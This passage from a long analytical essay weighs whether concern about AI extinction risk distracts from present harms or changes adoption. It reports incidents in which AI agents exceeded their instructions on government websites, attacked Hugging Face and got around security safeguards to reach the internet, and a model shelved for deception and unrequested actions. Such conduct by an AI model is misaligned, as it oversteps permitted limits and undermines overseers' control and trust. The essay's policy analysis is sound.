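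Ball thinks fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes need urgent legislation. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who has said that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball believes Coxon was sincere. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he blames a political culture that let the industry set "the terms of debate". He says the real counter-argument is about framing, not probabilities.

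Marcus (2026) goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thinks a decade of talk about extinction has, on net, made frontier companies richer and more powerful, which he considers a danger in itself. He also estimates that people worried about extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Work on present harms lost that money only if the donors would otherwise have funded such work, and they might have given it to malaria research instead.

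Other critics make weaker claims. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argue that as companies warn of existential risk from their own technology, the public that funds it should demand more than promises of economic growth. One could agree without believing that fear of extinction has displaced attention to other harms. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they also take long-term risks seriously, but that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both fail to address who is responsible for AI systems.

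In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the speculative risks that, in their view, dominated the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. A large share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination.

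The review is good evidence that researchers have written a great deal about present harms. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not sort the summit or G7 documents into the same 14 categories, so the review can't show how large the gap is between those documents and the research. The British government's discussion paper for Bletchley covered harms to society first and loss of control last. A summit can still neglect harms that its papers mention, but to show this, someone would have to count what the participants discussed and agreed.

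### Four supposed effects

Torben Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the complaint into an argument with premises. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate discussions of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
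4. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.

The other premise is that talk of existential risk, if it has these effects, distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so that author has a stake in the answer.

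Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose, but think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. They also accept that executives are prominent in AI policy. But executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies' framing is consistently about the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, for example, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

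Of these, Newsom's decisions are the best evidence because they show what one politician did when both kinds of bill reached him. A critic could answer that California might have passed stronger laws on deepfakes if its legislators had not spent time on the other bill. That is possible, but the critic is making the causal claim and so needs to provide evidence for it.

The reply about executives is less convincing. Their wealth explains why a minister will meet the head of OpenAI, but not why the minister asks about loss of control rather than the company's use of copyrighted books. Ball complains that fear of extinction makes insiders look like experts on what AI will do to the world. He notes that nobody seemed curious about how Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, had estimated the chance of extinction at above 10 per cent. To answer Ball, we would need records of what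 officials and executives discuss when they meet, which Swoboda and colleagues do not provide.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. They infer that OpenAI was limiting discussion of all harms rather than using extinction as a distraction. But a company could do both, since an executive can easily speak in general terms about superintelligence while employees keep quiet about particular faults.

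The comparison with tobacco can also support the critics. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks", according to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Swoboda and colleagues think this strategy would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation now. That is a good reason to doubt a deliberate plot, but a weaker answer to Stilgoe, who describes a smokescreen that nobody needs to have planned.

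Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum, though they concede that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction. Critics rarely say how much distraction they have in mind. A minister who spends one meeting in twenty on superintelligence has been distracted to some extent, but can still consider other harms in the remaining nineteen.

### What five headlines did to 10,800 people

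Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and their opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

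Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI would or could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
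| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-values account for this.

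Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly among people who had read about extinction, whereas they should have fallen if extinction distracted people. Only the increase in the first study is clearly more than chance. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It may mean that people who had read about extinction thought bias or job losses would matter less if they happened.

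The third study did not reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, which is fairly strong evidence against a large distraction effect among the Americans who took part. But half of the participants in the second study were British, and the published averages don't show whether the fall came from them. The third study had no British participants. It also had participants rate all the statements, whereas those in the second study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

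In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now. That conclusion is more modest and more accurate than the claim in the paper's title that such narratives do not distract.

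The experiments also did not test whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of other harms. The control group read nothing, so the researchers measured the effect of reading about extinction on top of what people already knew. But a newspaper has limited space, and an editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one on biased software. Readers would then hear less about bias, even if reading about extinction does not itself make them care less about it. One sitting with five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of coverage. The surveys asked some participants about AI policy and offered a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports effects only on ratings of risk.

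Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, responded to the study by admitting that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had tested, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither had happened, and cited President Biden's 2023 executive order as a case where safety and ethics campaigners had helped each other.

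### Searches, grants and messages

Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an analysis posted to an online forum in late 2023. Its author, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, asked whether the surge of extinction warnings that spring had reduced attention to present harms. Biden's executive order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The Bletchley summit better fitted the claim that extinction pushes other harms off the agenda, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with the other harms.

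The author also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, including present harms, campaigners and research bodies. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell slightly, and searches for Emily Bender rose. The other ten effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

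These estimates are weak evidence. They are accurate only if nothing except general interest in AI affected interest in existential risk and in the other topics at the same time, and the author admitted that something else probably did. Many people who search for copyright are also not thinking about AI. But the pattern is not what we would expect if existential risk were taking up everyone's attention.

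Grants are more informative because they show what funders spent money on. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings. So that funder, at least, did not abandon present harms. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so these figures could not show a slower change.

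Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise people in favour of AI regulation, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

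As campaigners, Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in finding a message that works, but they believe the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want a message about it to fail. If their finding is right, extinction can hardly have distracted the public from present harms, because the public never gave it much thought. Public interest may have grown since then. Hubinger's September 2026 post, which Marcus reproduces, had 37 million views.

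### Budgets, advisers and parliamentary time

The findings about the public don't show how institutions respond. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites and institutions largely decide the policy. The about 10,000 people they surveyed in five countries ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The people whose attention matters most may therefore be a few hundred officials, advisers and legislators, and no one has run the headline experiment on them.

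Institutions also face limits that survey participants don't. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about fraud. But if a regulator with ten technical staff assigns some of them to test frontier models, it has fewer left to audit hiring software.

Even so, a smaller share of the budget doesn't always mean less money. Suppose a ministry spends £10 million a year on AI risk, all of it on fraud and bias. Alarm about extinction brings in another £5 million, and ministers decide to spend 40 per cent of the new total on frontier models. Present harms now get £9 million, so they have lost £1 million. If the alarm had brought in £10 million instead, the same split would have given them £12 million, which is more than before. In general, present harms get

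(1 − *s*) × *B*

where *B* is the whole budget and *s* is the share that goes to existential risk. Critics tend to notice that *s* has gone up, and their opponents that *B* has. The agenda claim depends on whether the product is lower than it would otherwise have been.

The choice of advisers is harder to measure. British ministers disbanded two advisory bodies in 2023 while building up what became AISI. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) describes similar influence in Brussels. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on existential risk, became chair of one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

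The finished code lists four risks for developers to assess in every case. Discrimination is not one of them, although legislators had defined systemic risk broadly enough to include it. This roughly fits the claim that a focus on extinction pushes other harms off the agenda, because people known for their work on extreme risks helped to narrow the definition to that list. But Bengio chaired only one of the drafting groups, and the drafters may have thought that the Act's separate duties on hiring software and medical devices already covered discrimination. Earlier drafts and minutes might show whether anyone proposed adding discrimination and, if so, why the proposal failed.

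Parliamentary time is scarce too. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would have the government prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to UnHerd (2026). Well-funded causes have an advantage here because giving an MP a finished bill saves the MP work. But introducing a bill takes very little parliamentary time, and Sobel's bill would displace a bill on deepfakes only if it took debating time that the deepfakes bill would otherwise have had.

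### Which records would settle it?

Researchers could test the agenda claim using institutional records, most of which already exist. They could sort several governments' spending, staff time and witness lists by type of harm over several years. They could also sort the text of bills, using the categories that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues applied to research papers. They could then measure both sides of the supposed gap on the same scale.

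Migineishvili and colleagues examined 18 reports by American state committees. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so a focus on extinction probably didn't cause their weak treatment of present harms.

Counting would not be enough, because the agenda claim is about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers could compare how many questions MPs asked about AI fraud and bias in the weeks before and after Coxon resigned during the warnings of September 2026, and do the same for a technology that was not in the news. The critics would have evidence for their claim if questions about AI fraud and bias fell while the others held steady. If they rose instead, the warnings may have drawn attention to AI's harms in general. A few weeks would be too short to detect a change in budgets, so it would also help to ask the officials who divide the money which projects they turned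 down and what they funded instead.

### One safeguard or two?

People who reject the agenda claim often say that the two concerns support each other. One reason is that present systems may contribute to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes ways they could worsen existential risks that are already recognised. For example, Stuart Russell suggested to the Lords committee that AI systems might gradually make nuclear powers more hostile to each other. Someone worried about that has a reason to study how today's chatbots influence opinion, as does someone worried about misinformation.

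Another reason is that the same research can serve both concerns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that many principles of existential safety have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, which could lead to useful collaboration. But it acknowledges that it neglects many social issues, since it was written for people already worried about existential safety. Because compatible concerns don't automatically get equal attention, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, and want researchers on social harms to take part in political discussions alongside those who study catastrophes.

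Incident reporting could help address both extinction risk and other harms. Suppose the law required companies to report promptly whenever an AI system caused serious harm or got round a safeguard. The regulator would hear about an agent that left its test environment, and also about software that wrongly stopped people's benefits. Both incidents might have the same cause, such as a company failing to monitor its system. But this works only if the law defines an incident broadly. If companies had to report only containment failures and threats of mass casualties, the law would not help the people who lost their benefits.

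Other safeguards help with only one of the problems. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abuse from training data. This could make a chatbot treat its users more fairly, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping control. Conversely, Sobel's ban on superintelligence would not give an explanation or a right of appeal to a worker whom a scheduling program had wrongly flagged for discipline. A government with time for only one AI bill this session could please both camps by including incident reporting, but it would still have to decide whether the rest of the bill should address harms like the worker's or the risks of superintelligence.

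## How could attention to existential risk slow adoption, or speed it up?

Fear of extinction can slow the use of AI only by changing what people do. A doctor might refuse a tool, an investor might withhold money, a legislator might write a rule, or a developer might hold back a model. These decisions slow beneficial adoption only if someone goes without a useful product they would otherwise have had. Warnings can also speed adoption, for example by convincing a manager that AI is powerful enough to be worth buying.

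### Users who refuse

Fear puts users off directly only if they hear the warning, believe it, connect it with the product in front of them and are free to refuse that product. Suppose 1,000 hospital boards hear that AI may kill everyone. Of these, 400 take the warning seriously, 40 of the 400 think it has some bearing on scan-reading software, and two of the 40 turn the software down. I invented these numbers, but they illustrate that many people can believe a warning without adoption changing much.

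The link between the warning and the product is probably the weakest step. Refusing an AI tool that reads scans does almost nothing to prevent superintelligence, so a doctor who fully accepts the argument for existential risk still has little reason to refuse it. But people don't always reason this way, and fear of superintelligence may spread to everything called AI. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines don't show whether it does, because they didn't measure use of AI.

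### Investors who stay away

In 2026 investors backed Anthropic even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was giving the kind of warnings that Jensen Huang complained scare off investment. The company raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Two months earlier, Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. When he announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model, its shares rose by roughly 7 per cent as the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

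One morning's share price is weak evidence, though. Nolan also mentions rumours in the industry over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and these could also have moved the price.

Investment in Anthropic also doesn't fund hospital software. An investor who thinks AI is powerful and dangerous might buy shares in a leading developer but avoid a small medical start-up that could face new rules. To support Huang's claim, we would need figures on investment in such start-ups before and after the warnings, compared with investment in similar firms outside AI.

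### Rules and officials' time

Rules on how hospitals use AI are the most likely to slow its adoption there, and few of them stem from fear of extinction. In Europe, such rules mostly address present harms, and Britain has no law on frontier models.

A government can still affect adopters by restricting the models they use. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. This is the clearest case of a government slowing adoption, because the products were already on sale. But the White House order on frontier models that month gave much of the work to security and cyber agencies, which suggests that officials were more worried about misuse than extinction.

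Officials could also slow adoption by moving staff and money to AI safety from programmes that promote adoption. This would slow adoption only if those programmes would otherwise have kept the resources and used them to speed it up. British ministers did drop adoption from the tasks of the body that became AISI, but NHS England began its chest-scan programme in the same year. An official who understood hospital procurement might have shortened that programme's delays, but there is no evidence that anyone moved such an official to AI safety.

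### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Developers' decisions are easier to trace because the companies announced and explained them. OpenAI halted training twice in three months, first in July after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by August the company was also moving resources to safety.

The second halt came in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports a different trigger, that an internal model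 got around security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it did more than testers had asked without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

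Customers still had recent models, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026). A firm waiting for the improved agent therefore waited about a month longer than planned.

Anthropic slowed training, release and internal use at the same time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes steps the company had already taken. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also limited its own staff's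 use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delays to release and internal use "costly".

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models in a different way. According to its announcement "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An accountancy firm loses almost nothing under this arrangement. A small biology laboratory may lose more, since strong safeguards presumably block some harmless questions and applying for Mythos takes time. People hope for the greatest benefits from AI in medicine, so this restriction affects some of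 the most valuable uses.

| Decision | Stated reason | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training halts, July and September | Agents and models exceeding their limits | None at once; later models may arrive late |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unrequested actions in tests | A better agent arrived in November instead of October |
| Anthropic's training delay | Security of the model's weights, alignment | Next generation perhaps six weeks late |
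| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Misuse classifiers below standard | Some launches late |
| Restricted access to Mythos | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Most get the version with safeguards |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve others | Runaway self-improvement | No direct effect |

### Was it fear of extinction?

Of these decisions, the 14-day wait most clearly addresses existential risk. It is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better successors without human understanding, a step in many arguments that people could permanently lose control of AI. It also affects customers least directly, because it limits what Anthropic does with a model in its own research.

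The pause on general releases and the limits on Mythos were responses to misuse. A company that thought extinction impossible would still have reason to stop strangers from using its product to attack a power station or make a virus. These decisions therefore mainly reflect concern about catastrophic risk rather than existential risk.

The reasons for the training delay were mixed. Amodei said its two main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend. Theft matters mostly because of what a thief might do with the model. Poor alignment matters to people who fear losing control of AI, but also to a customer whose assistant deletes the wrong files. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of the company's general outlook than OpenAI's halts are.

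GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, and a company with no concern about existential risk might have shelved it too. Few firms would want an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. But developers test for deception partly because researchers worried about loss of control argued for it. With less attention to existential risk, the tests might have been weaker, and the model might have gone on sale in October. Customers would have had a worse product sooner, so it isn't obvious that shelving the model slowed *beneficial* adoption.

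The comparison with a less worried world is even harder for Anthropic. Amodei writes that his view of AI's risks, which he has worked on since at least 2016, led to the company's founding. If nobody had worried about losing control of AI, Claude might never have been built, let alone delayed. Its customers would presumably have bought another model, but counting Anthropic's restraint as an effect of the worry without also counting its products is misleading.

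### How much does six weeks change?

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks the training delay changes very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving methods with existing models and use the improvements when training starts in January.

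The group expects waiting periods to cause more delay. If Anthropic observed its 14-day wait for every new model during a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Because both analyses use the same model, their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

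These figures concern when AI reaches certain abilities, not when a hospital can buy a product, so they don't estimate a delay to adoption. If Anthropic starts training six weeks late and cannot make up the time, the product may be six weeks late even though dangerous capabilities are only three days late. A software company that adopts every new model within days might notice the delay, but most hospitals would not, because six weeks is short compared with the 12 months or more that the spinal-fracture project took to get from a contract to its first analysed scan.

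Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, and a commenter there asks whether the pause might be "safety-washing". The commenter suggests that Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend the following weeks refining them. In that case the pause would not affect customers. However, Nolan reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier. This leaves fewer people building models whatever the training schedule was, and it could slow the development of later models.

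### The case against the "doomers"

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known early case that people worried about extinction cause deaths by slowing AI. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he compared AI safety campaigners to two groups that supported Prohibition, Baptists who believed alcohol was harmful and bootleggers who profited from the ban. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was kept from existing would have prevented them.

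His examples include car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire in war. AI could plausibly prevent some of these, but the manifesto doesn't estimate how many or show that fear of extinction has delayed AI systems that would prevent them. Regulators of self-driving cars, for example, worry mainly about the cars hitting people. His argument also depends on the prevented AI doing more good than harm, which is what his opponents dispute.

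In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of Andreessen's premise. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and argues that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. He still wants to slow down, despite the harm delay would do, because he thinks AI's capabilities are improving faster than risk prevention.

Huang's version of the argument is about persuasion. In the January 2026 podcast, he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative", and that it was unhelpful to the public, industry and governments. If the warnings reduced investment in making AI safer, that would be a serious unintended effect, but he gave no example of an abandoned investment. He also heads a company that sells most of the chips used to train AI, so he has a great deal to lose if developers slow down. Parekh,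 who agrees with him, notes that Huang dissented from the September call for a slowdown, which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that fear of AI is leading to harmful regulation. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and held it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in November 2026, Sacks again alleged "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026).

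Of the three critics, Sacks gives the most specific mechanism, because one can check which companies the state laws affect. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, applies most of its requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and few start-ups earn that much. Other state laws do affect smaller firms, but many of them address deepfakes, chatbots for children or biased hiring, which concerned legislators without Anthropic's prompting. Sacks's claim would be stronger if he could identify a law that burdens small companies and that legislators passed because they feared extinction.

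In August 2025 Sacks also argued that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models performed about equally well and none had pulled ahead by improving itself. This was reasonable evidence against one prediction of a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't show whether the warnings delayed adoption. The argument has also become less convincing, because fifteen months later the head of a leading developer wanted the law to limit how quickly AI could improve AI.

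### Warnings that sell AI

A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that this helps sell AI, because if a technology could end civilisation, people will trust it with everyday tasks such as answering their emails. He thinks the warnings can be both sincere and good advertising. He points out that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI.

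The timing is consistent with his argument but doesn't establish it, because the models also improved enormously in those years. A system powerful enough to do harm also isn't necessarily useful. A manager may believe that a future system could escape human control and still doubt that today's version can reconcile her invoices. The danger would lead her to buy it only if she took it as evidence that the system could do her task, and the two may be unrelated.

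Serazio's own research suggests that advertisers don't rely on this inference. The themes he found in more than seventy AI commercials included efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. If fear of extinction sold software well, some companies would presumably have used it in their advertisements. Such fear may work better on investors, who are buying a share of what AI might become, than on customers, who need a product that works now.

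### Safeguards, checks and spare computers

Safeguards can let a company release a model that it would otherwise withhold. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable to the public with protections that it doesn't apply to Mythos, which has the same underlying model. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold the model only to a few approved organisations, concern about catastrophe widened adoption by leading to those safeguards. But the safeguards restricted adoption if Anthropic would otherwise have sold the unprotected version to everyone.

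Safeguards might also attract cautious buyers, as British committees have argued. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices because they bring a commercial advantage. His evidence is mostly about recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says only that a similar effect "sometimes" occurs with customers. This is an executive's account of his own company, and he doesn't say how many customers chose Claude for its safety or would otherwise have bought no AI.

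Buyers who cannot inspect a model may rely on someone else's inspection, as lenders rely on audited accounts. AI assurance firms sell such inspections, including testing, auditing and certification. In *Assuring a responsible future for AI* (2024), the British government counted 524 firms supplying these services in the UK and estimated that they contributed about £1 billion to the economy. Some of this spending may give a hospital the confidence to buy, while some may only add to the cost of a purchase it would have made anyway, and the total doesn't separate the two.

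Funding motivated by concern about extreme risks covers only part of this work, and not the part most adopters need. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access". They can examine whether its models are dangerous and whether its controls work. A hospital would also want to know how often a scan reader misses tumours in its own patients, which requires a different test on different data.

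Slowing development could also free computing power for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers disclose how they use their computing power and then shift capacity away from research on more capable models. In their example, such research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, while serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The company could then handle about 2.7 times as much use with the same machines, and might lower its prices.

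This would speed adoption only if a shortage of computing power was limiting customers' use of AI, and developers might buy fewer chips if they could not use them for research. The percentages are also illustrative, not measurements from a real company. Still, the proposal comes from people who want to prevent an AI takeover, and its immediate effect could be to make more AI available to everyone.

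### The nuclear precedent

Andreessen's manifesto compares AI with nuclear power. He thinks excessive precaution kept Western countries from building nuclear plants on a large scale. Like AI, nuclear power offers large benefits, and many people associate it with catastrophe. Construction slowed dramatically in the United States and much of Europe, but reactors were also expensive, so the slowdown alone doesn't show how much fear contributed.

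In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (2019), Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues asked Americans to choose a mix of electricity sources for 2050. Some participants saw the names of the technologies, while others saw information about their risks without the names. Both groups faced the same task, so cost can't explain a difference between their choices. The researchers concluded that dread of nuclear power led people to choose about 40 per cent less of it than they would have chosen based on its risks alone.

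This is good evidence that fear can reduce people's support for a technology by more than its measured dangers would justify. But participants were designing an imaginary electricity supply, whereas utilities decided whether to order real reactors. American utilities had cut their orders sharply by the mid-1970s, several years before the accident at Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and construction costs rose. Fear may have contributed to the rise in construction costs by leading to stricter rules and longer disputes. An experiment that holds cost constant leaves out this effect, and a historian who attributes the whole slowdown to cost may overlook it as well.

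The comparison between nuclear power and AI fails in several ways. A nuclear plant takes years to build, needs a licence and can be challenged in court by its neighbours, who have no such power to stop someone from subscribing to a chatbot. People also give up little by opposing a reactor, since electricity from gas serves them just as well, whereas someone who refuses AI may lose a tool that saves her an hour a day. Finally, the nuclear accident people fear would happen at the plant itself, but the AI system they expect to escape control is not the one that reads a hospital's scans.

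Data centres are a closer match because they are large, need local permission and have neighbours who can object. Opposition to them was growing in 2026. If fear of extinction made that opposition more successful, it could raise the price of AI even for people who don't fear it. But residents also object to the noise and the use of water and power, so a researcher would have to separate those complaints from the fear, as Abdulla and colleagues did for nuclear power.

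## What do firms and users say holds adoption back?

Official agencies in the United States, Britain and the EU have asked firms why they don't use AI, and the most common answers are that the firm has no use for it or lacks the skills. If fear of extinction kept many firms from using AI, some would probably have said so. But the agencies' published lists of possible answers don't include existential risk, so its absence from the results is weaker evidence than it looks.

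It is also unclear how many firms have not adopted AI, because published adoption rates for the United States at the end of 2025 differ by a factor of four.

### Eighteen, 41 or 78 per cent

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three measures of adoption. About 18 per cent of American firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. All three figures could be right because they measure different things.

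Suppose a town has nine shops with 10 employees each and a factory with 910. Only the factory uses AI, and only the 50 people in its accounts office work with it. Then 10 per cent of the town's firms use AI, 91 per cent of its workers are at a firm that uses it, and 5 per cent use it themselves.

The Census Bureau's business survey, which produced the 18 per cent, counts every firm equally, as in the first of these figures. The Atlanta Fed surveys executives and weights their answers by employment, as in the second. The 41 per cent comes from a survey of individuals. The choice of method matters a great deal in the United States because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of firms but employ about 27 per cent of workers.

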